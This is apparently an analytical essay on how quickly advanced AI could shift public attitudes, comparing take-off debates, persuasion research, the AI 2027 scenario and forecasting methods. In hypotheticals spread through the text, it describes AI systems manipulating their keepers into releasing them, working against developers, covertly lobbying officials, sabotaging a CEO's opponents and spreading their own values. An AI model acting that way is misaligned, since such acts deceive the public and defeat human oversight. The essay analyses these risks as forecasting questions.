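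Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about, among other things, how much warning people would get. Paul Christiano, who expects a slower take-off, predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which would be hard to overlook. Attitudes would have had several years to start changing by the time AI became incredibly powerful. People would already have lived through strange events and would probably be alarmed.

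Eliezer Yudkowsky mainly expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until a superintelligence suddenly killed everyone. He thought regulation and reluctance would keep weaker AI from transforming the economy first. He pointed out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the wait was "bureaucratic time". He also doubted that people would respond sensibly to a warning. In his view, governments were alarmed during the Covid pandemic but still let regulators work at a leisurely pace.

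Events since 2021 favour Christiano on reach. More than a billion people were using ChatGPT every week before any model could do an Epoch employee's job. But using a chatbot to plan meals does not prepare people for a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky's doubts about institutions do not depend on how many people use chatbots.

### Superpersuasion and large numbers of copies

Nick Bostrom described how an AI with superhuman skill at social manipulation might talk its keepers into releasing it, recruit human supporters, or persuade governments to adopt a policy. All of these could happen quickly because they require influence over particular people rather than a population.

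In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes estimated how likely each of three kinds of system was to become technically possible at least a year before AI could make strategic plans over long periods. The estimates assume that somebody spends about $100 million on the project, and Barnes called them "very made-up numbers".

| System | What it would achieve with about half of people | Probability |
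|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | They trust it above other sources for the next few days, despite a warning that it may lie | 15% |
| Companion | After some months, it influences their opinions as much as a charismatic partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | They take its advice on things they can't check and let it filter their information | 30% |

Even the first of these would not need to convert anyone permanently. Barnes points out that a persuader only has to win enough trust that people come back before the effect wears off. That would get around the fading that limits current AI persuasion.

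One reason to think such systems are possible is that a company with $100 million could pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations and train a model on the results. However, the reward model in the 2025 *Science* experiments brought only modest gains, although it learned from far fewer conversations. Barnes also argues against easy gains on evolutionary grounds. People who were easy to manipulate would have done badly for most of human history, so natural selection has probably removed the most obvious weaknesses.

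Some defenders of AI 2027 think superpersuasion isn't necessary, because millions of copies of an AI with merely expert political skill could together achieve what no single expert could. The scenario has 400,000 copies of its most advanced model, Agent-5, at the end of 2027. If each copy held back-to-back 14-minute conversations around the clock, they would complete about 41 million a day, enough to talk to every adult in the United States within a week. If each conversation worked as well as those in the 2026 persuasion contest, the average attitude would move by about 14 points that week, but most of the effect would fade, leaving a shift of roughly 2 points.

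But existing chatbots already serve more people than that. The limit today is how many people want to spend 15 minutes discussing a policy, not the number of copies. More copies would help most with work that doesn't depend on the public's attention, such as drafting legislation, advising officials or following every local dispute in the country.

Coordination could also make small advantages add up. Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that a tool that helped ideas spread 10% better would matter a great deal. If people pass an idea on 20 times and it reaches 10% more people each time than it otherwise would, its final audience is 6.7 times as large (1.1²⁰). Few ideas would keep that advantage for 20 rounds, though, because movements compete for the same audience. Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to leave the world with fewer and stronger ideologies, because large movements would have more money and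 data to build better tools. He gave only a 5% chance that this problem was more important than AI alignment, the task of making AI pursue the goals people intend.

Superpersuasion and large numbers of copies would shorten different stages of attitude change. A superpersuader could make the effect of each contact stronger and longer-lasting. A large group of expert copies could make more contacts and target them better, but each person would still forget most of what they heard.

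### How opinion changes in AI 2027

AI 2027 describes two endings. In the one where OpenBrain decides to keep racing its Chinese rival, a superintelligence wins over a government and then the public. The table gives the main dates, starting before the endings split.

| Date in the scenario | What happens to the AI | How people respond |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | OpenBrain releases a cheap version of Agent-3 | 25% of Americans approve of the company and 60% disapprove; 10% call an AI a close friend |
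| October 2027 | A leaked memo warns that Agent-4 may be working against its developers | The public reacts angrily; an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 |
| November 2027 | OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally | The committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy; the US rejects a pause, although most Americans favour negotiations |
| December 2027 | Members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders get access | Almost everyone with access uses it for hours a day; the national mood is very optimistic |
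| Mid-2028 | OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public | People accept losing their jobs; many sceptics soften after long conversations |
| 2029 | A joint US–Chinese system replaces it | Trust grows with every week that nothing goes wrong |

In the AI 2027 scenario, the people with the most influence change their minds first. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials months before ordinary people can talk to it. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of staying in control. By then the public has still never used Agent-5, and the public's earlier anger has had little effect on policy. A survey of public attitudes would therefore have been a poor guide to how much time was left to keep control.

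AI 2027 deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could convince anyone of anything. Its superintelligent AI, Agent-5, does ordinary lobbying, gives unusually good advice and trades favours. It mostly pushes people towards decisions they already wanted to make. According to AI 2027, the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

This makes the account of the government fairly believable, but it does less to explain the public's change of mood. The public is furious about AI in October but optimistic by the holidays, which the scenario attributes to fast economic growth, friendlier politics and impressive new apps. A mood can improve in two months, as it might after an election or a cut in petrol prices, but a lasting rise in approval of AI would probably take longer. Even at its fastest, support for same-sex marriage in the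 United States took six years to rise by 20 points. The scenario gives no approval figures after July 2027, so it isn't clear how large a change in attitudes it describes.

Broader trust takes longer to develop in AI 2027, where public attitudes are among the last things to change even though the scenario involves superintelligence. Most people do not think developers have solved alignment until the end of 2029, about a year and a half after Agent-5's public release.

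The scenario also depends on one company having a clear lead. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead gives OpenBrain two rivals that are only a month behind going into 2027. Officials could then compare advice from several advanced systems, which might expose a slant that a single system could hide. This comparison would help less if the systems had similar leanings or made deals with each other.

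### How far subtle manipulation could shift the odds

An online discussion of a related scenario produced some of the few numerical estimates of what political manipulation by AI could achieve. In the scenario, Agent-5 is secretly loyal to OpenBrain's chief executive. It slightly sabotages his opponents and slants the media in his favour, without doing anything obvious. One participant doubted that an AI merely better than humans at politics could raise the chief executive's odds of becoming a dictator more than tenfold.

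Multiplying odds is different from multiplying a probability. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 10 gives 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%.

| Probability without manipulation | After multiplying the odds by 10 | Multiplier needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 999 |
| 1% | 9% | 99 |
| 10% | 53% | 9 |

Manipulation that multiplied the odds by 10 would therefore usually fail to produce a very unlikely outcome, but could easily decide a close contest. The same participant thought there was a better than 10% chance that the US would have rejected a pause in AI 2027 without manipulation. If so, Agent-5 could make rejection at least as likely as not by multiplying the odds by 9. Turning a company's chief executive into a dictator would be much harder.

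After others pointed out that AI 2027 describes Agent-5 as wildly superhuman at politics, not just better than people, the participant changed position and gave the plan a better than 50% chance of success with skills like that. The disagreement was mostly about how quickly an AI would gain such skills and how much they would help, and neither side had data on this. The person who proposed the factor of 10 described it as a low-confidence guess.

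### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that AI will transform society over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, people deciding to use those products, and the wider changes in organisations, norms and laws that follow. Each stage has its own speed limit. Their argument would therefore still hold if AI methods suddenly became much better, because a better method has no effect until people build something with it and change how they work.

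Electricity is the main historical example of delayed gains from a new technology. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, economists could find little effect of electric motors in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric one. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people.

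Safety concerns further slow the adoption of AI where mistakes can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis had looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Because a mistake on the road can kill someone, self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself.

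An AI system can be widely available but little used. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The history of electricity is strong evidence about how quickly AI could change jobs, hospitals and laws, but weaker evidence about private attitudes, which can change without reorganizing factories. A landlord who asks a chatbot whether to accept an unmarried couple doesn't need a regulator's permission to follow its advice, and OpenAI doesn't have to run a clinical trial before the chatbot answers her. Attitudes change slowly mostly because adults tend to return to their settled views, and that history doesn't show how a superintelligence would affect this tendency.

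Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a fast take-off and consider superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, incoherent, so they do not try to describe the effects of such a system. They present slow change as their median expectation, without attaching probabilities. Someone who thinks a rapid take-off has a 10% chance could accept most of their essay and still want to know what would happen if one occurred.

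### Whether defences would keep up

Societies also adapt to new forms of influence. Kokotajlo notes that people have learned to recognise older propaganda, and that the advantage has probably shifted back and forth between persuasion and defences against it, as it has between weapons and armour. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the circuit breakers that regulators introduced after automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010. These halt trading when prices move too fast.

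Adaptation takes time, though, and a take-off could leave too little. Suppose developing a defence against each new persuasion technique takes a year. People would be protected half of the time if a new technique appeared every two years, but defenders would always be about six techniques behind if one appeared every two months. Kokotajlo similarly points out that a tool that learns from millions of conversations can adjust much faster than propagandists who had to wait for signs that their work was succeeding.

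AI could help defenders too, but it could do less to speed up defences that depend on new laws or on people learning whom to distrust. Some defences also work against any persuasion technique. For example, if a person won't discuss politics with a chatbot, newer models can't reach them any more easily than older ones.

### Ways around the slow stages

A superintelligence might avoid some of these delays by changing only a few minds. The oversight committee in AI 2027 votes 6–4, so two members could have reversed its decision by switching sides. Advisers who talk to an official for hours every day have far more opportunity to influence them than a persuader in a 14-minute experiment, so lobbying that would otherwise take years could take weeks.

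Capturing decision-makers would change policy, but attitudes might not follow. A government that adopted an unpopular policy on an AI's advice would still face angry voters, unless it stopped holding elections. Some people come to approve of what the law makes them do, but that can take years. An AI could therefore gain power quickly this way without social attitudes changing at all.

Existing products could also speed up the change. In 2021, Barnes expected persuasive companions and assistants to take several years to spread, and concluded that they would matter only if take-off was fairly slow. Much of that spread has since happened. A company could now give a billion accounts access to a superintelligence overnight, which would cut the reach stage in the example from 24 months to perhaps 2 and the total to 40.

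That assumes people would discuss the relevant subjects with it. Political conversations are a tiny share of chatbot use now, and a more capable model would not necessarily raise that share. A superintelligent assistant might raise it if it were so useful that people asked it about everything. It could also influence attitudes through its answers on other subjects.

Changing people's circumstances could have the most durable effect. Suppose a superintelligence made building so cheap that a town had more flats than tenants. Landlords who refused unmarried couples would lose rent every month, and many would start accepting them without anyone arguing for it. After a few years without problems, they might well stop disapproving. This fits the panel surveys, which found more lasting change where a person's surroundings supported it.

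But this route runs into the physical and legal delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Someone has to approve the plans and build the flats. In AI 2027, the robot economy produces a million robots a month by the end of 2028, yet new medicines still move through the US regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" speed. If the flats took three years to build and landlords took another three to get used to their new tenants, attitudes would change no faster than in the original example, though the change might be more likely to last.

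Better living conditions might also fail to change attitudes in the way an AI or its owner wanted. Technology that made homes cheap could also put homeowners out of work. In July 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain has its most useful product yet, but most Americans disapprove of it, largely because they fear for their jobs. By mid-2028, generous government support has made people happy to be replaced. They could react the opposite way if the government paid more slowly or if they valued work for its own sake.

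Of the three routes, existing products seem the most likely to shorten the time to a broad change in attitudes, because they don't require new infrastructure or political control. The 36 months of attitude change in the example would still remain. To shorten that period substantially, a superintelligence would need either persuasive effects that last much longer than any measured so far or the ability to change daily life within months.

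### An AI that promotes its values openly

An AI might also shift attitudes without a take-off or any attempt to seize power. The essay *Partial value takeover without world takeover* considers an AI that has unusual values and is cleverer and more eloquent than most people, but not nearly powerful enough to take over the world. The essay argues that such an AI might do best to write articles, make videos or mention its values in the billions of conversations it has every day. Many discussions of AI risk assume instead that it would hide its aims until it could win.

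The paper's example is an AI that likes red vertical stripes near the letter X. The AI could design a flag with that pattern and attach it to a popular cause. People could then spread the flag without understanding why the AI wanted it.

In expected value, a 1% chance of controlling the whole future is worth about the same as a guaranteed 1% share of it, and a moderately powerful AI may find the guaranteed share much easier to get. This argument holds only if the AI is satisfied with a share. An AI that wanted every single thing to be striped, or that expected rivals to take its share away later, might still prefer to wait.

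Openness would give people more time to react than a hidden plan would. A developer who noticed a chatbot praising stripes could retrain it, and users could switch to another. But if the change seemed harmless, they might have no reason to do either. The essay leaves open whether gradual influence of this kind would be bad, since people might enjoy the new symbols as much as the old ones.

This route would also be hard to date. It could begin with systems much weaker than Agent-5, and at first it would look like any other fashion. By the time a rapid take-off began, people might already hold some of the values that an AI had been promoting for years. Observers would then attribute the change to the take-off, even though most of it had happened earlier.

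## How forecasters estimate the speed of social change

Nobody has yet seen a highly capable AI change a whole population's attitudes, so forecasters have to estimate the speed indirectly. They can compare the new case with past ones, multiply measured factors, ask experts, write a detailed scenario or simulate a population.

### Past cases

With a reference class, a forecaster counts how many past cases had the outcome in question and uses that rate as a first estimate. One simple formula for this is Laplace's rule of succession:

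probability = (cases with the outcome + 1) ÷ (all cases + 2)

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that opinion on an issue will show a lasting change within four years. In Vaisey and Kiley's panel surveys, a model that assumes no lasting change failed to fit about 91 of 536 combinations of question and panel. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of changes and two to the number of cases, gives 92 ÷ 538, or 17%. If the forecaster instead used a list of five famous changes, such as the one on same-sex marriage, the rule would give 6 ÷ 7, or 86%.

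Both forecasters did the arithmetic correctly, but the second used cases that came to mind because opinion had changed, which is the usual mistake with this method. The 17% figure also has problems, because it includes very small changes along with large ones and neither set of cases includes a technology that a billion people talk to. A forecaster has to adjust for that by judgement, and the adjustment may affect the estimate more than the count does.

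### Multiplying measured parts

Another method is the calculation from the first section:

shift in the population's average = reach × effect on each person × share of the effect that remains

About 8% of US adults told Pew that they used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Suppose each of them had one persuasive conversation in favour of the same policy, and their attitudes shifted as much as Hackenburg and colleagues measured in people who returned for their follow-up: 12.9 points immediately and 1.9 points at a median of ten months. The average attitude of all adults would move by about 1.0 point (0.08 × 12.9), and 0.15 points would remain ten months later.

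| Reach | Shift at once | Shift after ten months | Range from the study's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.26 |
| 30% | 3.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| 100% | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |

Ordinary polls would not detect a shift of 0.15 points. If ratings vary as much as they do in the hypothetical town of 100 people, detecting the shift would take an experiment with about half a million people in each group.

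The next table starts from the 0.15-point estimate and changes one assumption at a time, using values from earlier sections. The low figure for reach is the share of adults who wanted voting suggestions from a chatbot, and the high figure is the share who have ever used one. The low figure for the immediate effect comes from models that had no instructions to persuade.

| Assumption | Low and high values | Shift after ten months |
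|---|---|---|
| Reach | 3% to 49% | 0.06 to 0.93 |
| Effect left after ten months | 0.4 to 3.3 points | 0.03 to 0.26 |
| Immediate effect, with the same share remaining | 3.5 to 15.9 points | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| Conversations that favour the policy, with the rest against it | 50% to 100% | 0 to 0.15 |

Reach changes the result most, by a factor of about 16. Direction is the only assumption that can reduce the result to zero. If 60% of the conversations argued for the policy and 40% against, four-fifths of the shift would cancel out, leaving 0.03 points.

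Multiplying best guesses also hides how uncertain the product is. Suppose three independent factors could each be up to four times too high or too low. At the same level of confidence, their product could be about 11 times (4 to the power of √3) too high or too low. If all three were off by a factor of four in the same direction, the product would be off by a factor of 64.

The estimate probably overstates what one conversation would do outside a paid experiment. Participants had agreed to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues excluded people who dropped out before the conversation or failed an engagement check. The debaters had also chosen, by vote, the policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and the AI argued for the same ones, so attitudes on an average political issue might be harder to shift.

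The control group talked about something non-political, but in ordinary life a chat with an AI may replace a news article or an argument with a friend. If the article would have moved someone by 3 points in the same direction, the AI would add only about 10 points beyond that. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers need to find out how often AI conversations replace other influences before anyone can use effects per conversation to estimate effects on society. They also point out that existing attitudes and limited attention have always held back lasting change on a large scale, and that AI does not obviously remove either obstacle.

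But repeated conversations and people's influence on each other could raise the total. The figures for full reach are especially doubtful because they are based on results from paid volunteers but include people who would never open a political chat.

### Expert panels

A panel asks many people the same precisely worded question and usually reports the median answer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, describes LEAP, a panel in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys 339 experts from industry, academia and policy every month. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions).

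Many of LEAP's questions concern technology and business. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, for example, covers AI research, company valuations, hiring and infrastructure. But several recent surveys cover social effects. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a question about personal relationships, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers democracy and regulation, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers life satisfaction. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, gives the spread of LEAP's answers on AI at work.

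| What LEAP asked | Experts | Spread or other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US adults with daily AI companionship in 2030 | 15% | – |
| Share of US working hours with AI assistance in 2030 | 18% | a quarter of experts said over 30% and a tenth said over 40%; the public said 10% |
| Year by which the US, UK or EU has an even chance of having restricted an AI release | 2030 | 25% chance by 2028, 75% by 2034 |
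| Chance that two more of the largest economies become authoritarian by 2040, if AI progress is rapid | about 25% | – |
| Will AI make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over 20 years? | 68.4% said yes | superforecasters 50.9%, public 66.7% |
| Average life satisfaction worldwide in 2040, from 0 to 10 | about 5.5 to 5.6 | no group's median was above 6.1 in any scenario |

None of these questions is about how fast people's attitudes would change after an AI release, and no other panel or forecasting platform appears to have published one on that topic.

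The question on life satisfaction comes closest to a forecast of changing attitudes, because it asks respondents to predict a future survey result under different speeds of AI progress. The world average was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, most of the median forecasts imply a rise of only about 1 or 2 points in 15 years, even if AI progress is rapid. Respondents pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid pandemic had barely moved the average. But AI may affect people's ratings of their own lives quite differently from their views on a policy or an unmarried couple.

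LEAP also asked where AI will rank by 2040 on a scale of technologies by their impact on society. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it will rank with electricity and a 35% chance that it will rank higher. Even a correct forecast would be little help in estimating how attitudes will change, because a technology can transform daily life, as electricity did, with no agreed effect on opinions about marriage, for example.

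A panel's median can hide a lot of disagreement. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts. For working hours, one expert in ten gave a figure more than twice the median.

Differences in wording can also make a forecast look as if it has already been exceeded. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet already have social interactions with AI. LEAP's 15% forecast for 2030 is for daily companionship, which is a narrower category.

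A forum post, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, describes a more serious problem. LEAP asked what percentage of its panel members in 2030 would describe AI progress as rapid, but its report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. An expert who is sure progress will be moderate might still expect 20% of the panel to call it rapid. She would answer 20%, although she thinks the probability of rapid progress is close to zero.

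Another post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), cites a 2023 survey by the same institute in which different wording changed an estimate of existential risk by a factor of 750,000. That case is extreme and involves a very small probability, which people find hard to judge, but answers to a question about a superintelligence's influence on society might be similarly sensitive to wording.

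### Forecasting platforms

On platforms such as Manifold and Metaculus, anyone can make a forecast. Manifold's users bet play money, and the prices serve as probabilities, while Metaculus combines its users' estimates. In Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, users forecast Americans' attitudes toward AI. The answer is the share who say AI's benefits for society outweigh its drawbacks minus the share who say the reverse, in YouGov's latest US poll of 2026.

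YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that in August 2025, 25% of respondents said the benefits of AI were greater than the drawbacks and 36% said the drawbacks were greater, a net figure of −11. Traders on the prediction market Manifold gave a 34% chance that the 2026 figure would be below −20 and a 15% chance that it would be zero or higher. Their median was about −14, a fall of around 3 points. Sampling error alone could produce a change of about 6 points between two polls of 1,128 people, so the 2026 poll couldn't confirm a fall that small even if the traders were exactly right.

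The market is about attitudes to AI, so it is a poor measure of AI's influence on attitudes. Americans could turn against AI because of job losses or accidents, without a chatbot persuading anyone. Attitudes to AI also differ between countries. Worldwide, the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

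Some forecasting questions can be decided by a one-point change in a poll, which could easily be chance. For example, Manifold's *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup* resolves "yes" if at least 13% of Americans say AI does more good than harm, and "no" if the figure stays at 12%.

### How accurate forecasts for 2025 were

The website AI Digest ran a survey for 2025 that covered both AI's abilities and its effects, so forecasts of the two can be compared directly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* graded the answers of 421 people. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030.

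| What the survey asked about | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 2% (later 24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, a test of hacking skill | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 55% (later 71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
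| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Forecasters predicted AI abilities fairly well, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and predicted more than three times as much public concern as there was. They expected concern to rise by about 1.6 percentage points, and it rose by about 0.2. The estimate in Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* was closer, at 1.15%, but still nearly twice the actual figure.

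Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a success rate means little unless we know how hard the questions were. A forecast of no change is a useful baseline. For scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, that forecast would have been off by at least 17 points, while the median forecast was off by less than one. For public concern, a forecast of no change would have been far more accurate than the median forecast.

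Only one of the survey's 11 questions concerned public opinion, so there is little else to compare its result with. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author took part, lists the other ten as five on tests of ability, four on OpenAI's risk categories and one on revenue. The public opinion question measured which problems people had in mind rather than their attitudes. If each of the four Gallup polls behind the result interviewed about 1,000 people, the 0.625% represents roughly 25 people.

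One of those risk categories was persuasion. The median forecaster gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its persuasion rating from medium to high. OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April 2025, so nobody could score the forecasts on this question, the one closest to superpersuasion.

Forecasts of AI ability can also be too low. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected the best AI at the end of the year to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success. Before the survey closed, a published figure already gave 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

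AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) reports that the group's staff, including Daniel Kokotajlo, did particularly well on the public concern question compared with other participants. Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 overall, and two colleagues came 10th and 16th. The group's survey for 2026 includes public opinion again, which should provide another test.

### Written scenarios

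Forecasters can also write a scenario. They start with the present, decide what would probably happen next, and repeat this month by month or year by year. They may use trends, expert advice and the other methods. The result is a story with dates, which, unlike a single percentage, can show how events affect each other.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives readers specific hypotheses to examine, even if that exact version is unlikely. For example, if a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening. Readers can easily forget how unlikely the full sequence is because details make a story more convincing.

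Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post from 2021, is the best-known scenario old enough to check. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges it almost entirely right, with three exceptions: the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 rather than 2024, AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025, and the expected rise in AI propaganda did not happen. The blog's author helped write AI 2027 with Kokotajlo, so this isn't an independent review.

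The two wrong dates were too late, and the prediction about propaganda was too early or simply wrong. Kokotajlo predicted the adoption of chatbots more accurately than their use to influence people. He expected AI assistants to catch on by 2026, and ChatGPT alone now has more than a billion weekly users.

The blog Second Thoughts quotes someone who apparently co-wrote AI 2027 as saying that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". That assessment may need updating, since campaigns have started texting voters with AI, but those campaigns have published no evidence that the conversations changed anyone's views.

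AI 2027 has a shorter track record. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace on average. At that rate, what takes a year in the scenario would take about 18 months. The average combines different kinds of progress, and someone involved in the grading says in a comment on Second Thoughts that revenue was ahead of the scenario.

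That grade is little help in judging the scenario's account of public opinion, because the scenario's approval ratings for OpenBrain are for July 2027 and nobody can check them yet. The authors also graded their own work, although they published a result that counts against them.

These records suggest treating the stages of social change separately. The 2025 survey and AI 2027 both underestimated AI companies' revenue, which reflects how many customers they have and how much those customers pay. The 2021 scenario predicted too much propaganda, and the 2025 forecasters overestimated public concern. These errors are too few to establish a rule, but they are consistent with AI's reach growing faster than forecasters expect and public opinion responding more slowly.

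### Simulated populations

A newer method uses language models to simulate people. Researchers describe a person to a model, show it a message or another simulated person's opinion, and record its response. They can repeat experiments that would be too expensive, slow or harmful to run on real people.

The most encouraging evidence concerns short survey experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to respond to such experiments as various Americans might. The effects it predicted correlated strongly with the effects in real participants.

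A strong correlation between predicted and actual effects would help a forecaster choose the most persuasive of several messages, but the predictions could still be too large or too small. If the real effects of three messages were 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicted 3, 6 and 9, the correlation would be perfect even though every prediction was three times too large. Predicting the answers people give immediately after a message also leaves out how long the effect lasts and how far it spreads, and the speed of social change largely depends on both.

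In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) tried to simulate how attitudes spread. They gave each of a billion simulated people one of 10,000 profiles from the World Values Survey, which records people's age, education, country and other characteristics. They then connected everyone in a network where a few people had very many contacts, and treated the best-connected 20% as influencers and the rest as their followers.

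Each simulated person agreed, disagreed or was neutral about a statement, such as "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment". In each of 100 rounds, about 2 million influencers contacted all their followers, who might change their view in response. Because asking a language model about every contact would have cost too much, the researchers asked Gemini 2.0 Flash about roughly 400,000 contacts per statement and trained a much smaller model to imitate its answers. They stored the smaller model's predictions for all 900 million combinations of profiles and opinions, so the simulation only had to look up each result.

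When half of the influencers agreed that AI would cause mass unemployment and half were neutral, opinion moved clearly towards agreement. When half disagreed and half were neutral, it moved towards neutrality. For the statement that the Earth is flat, opinion moved towards disagreement even though half of the influencers agreed and none disagreed.

These results may reflect the language model more than they reflect people. Followers' starting opinions were random, so about a third began by agreeing that the Earth is flat, which is not true of any known society. The simulated public then moved towards the views that Gemini treats as plausible. A real public might move the same way on a settled scientific question but not on a moral one.

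In five runs of the simulation on the flat-Earth statement, each with a different random choice of influencers, the share holding each opinion varied by less than 0.01% of its value. This consistency does not show that the results are accurate. Small changes in the set-up, such as the language of the conversation, made far more difference. On whether short videos reduce attention spans, simulated people changed their view in 30% of contacts in Chinese and 25% in French.

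Guan and colleagues tested whether the small model matched the language model it imitated, but did not compare the simulated shifts in opinion with those in a real population. On the unemployment statement, the two models differed by 8.6 percentage points in how often simulated people changed their view, and four alternatives to the small model did no better. The closest comparison with real people used a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to split 100 units of money. The simulated players offered 41 on average, within the 40 to 50 common in human experiments, but how people split money is weak evidence about how opinions spread.

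A round in the simulation has no fixed length, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, so the simulation can't show how long a change would take. Guan and colleagues say researchers should treat its results as hypotheses to test, not as evidence about real societies.

A useful test of a simulation is whether it can reproduce a past change. Researchers could start one with American opinion on same-sex marriage in 1996 and compare its results with Gallup's polls from the following years. That would be too easy for a language model that has read about what happened next, so a fairer test would be to record predictions for the next few years now and check them later.

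### Writing a question that events can settle

A forecast can be scored only if the question leaves little room for argument about the answer. "Will AI change social attitudes quickly?" fails because people could disagree about every important word. A better version names the population, the survey question, the size of the change and the date:

*On a scale from 0 to 100, will US adults' average agreement with the statement "landlords should rent to unmarried couples" be at least 5 points higher in December 2028 than in December 2026?*

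The question also has to name a survey that will still exist and use the same wording, and this requirement often isn't met. Pew Research Center asked in 2024 whether people had ever used a chatbot and in 2026 whether they ever use one, which may explain part of the rise in American chatbot use from 33% to 49%. Forecasters can agree in advance how to handle such changes. Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* specified that if Gallup introduced a separate category for AI, the answer would normally be the sum of the two categories.

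Small differences in definition can decide the answer to a forecasting question. In a survey that closed in June 2026, LEAP asked when a government would restrict an AI system's initial release. Shortly afterward, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

The required change should be larger than the survey's sampling error. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed about 1,300 American adults in each of two recent surveys for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If ratings varied as much as in the hypothetical town, chance alone could change the average by about 2 points between surveys of that size. A 5-point threshold would be safely above that, but a threshold of 1.9 points, the lasting shift estimated above if every adult had one persuasive conversation, would not.

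The hardest part is estimating what would have happened without AI, because attitudes to unmarried tenants might have changed anyway. LEAP therefore asks for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. The difference between the two forecasts shows how much effect forecasters expect AI to have. Only one of the scenarios can happen, so nobody will be able to score the other forecast.

Another option is to compare people who get a system early with similar people who get it later:

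effect of AI = change among early users − change among later users

If agreement rises from 50 to 54 in the first group and from 50 to 52 in the second, the estimated effect is 2 points. This estimate is valid only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The Annenberg survey separates its results by how much people use AI, but heavy users' attitudes may already have been changing differently from everyone else's. A developer could avoid this problem by randomly choosing who gets access first, but it would have to keep the second group waiting for months to measure a lasting change.

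To estimate speed, forecasters need to answer the same question for several dates, not just one. If they gave a 5% chance of the 5-point rise by December 2027, 20% by December 2029 and 55% by December 2032, their median estimate would be sometime in 2032. A second survey a year after the threshold is reached would show whether the change had lasted.
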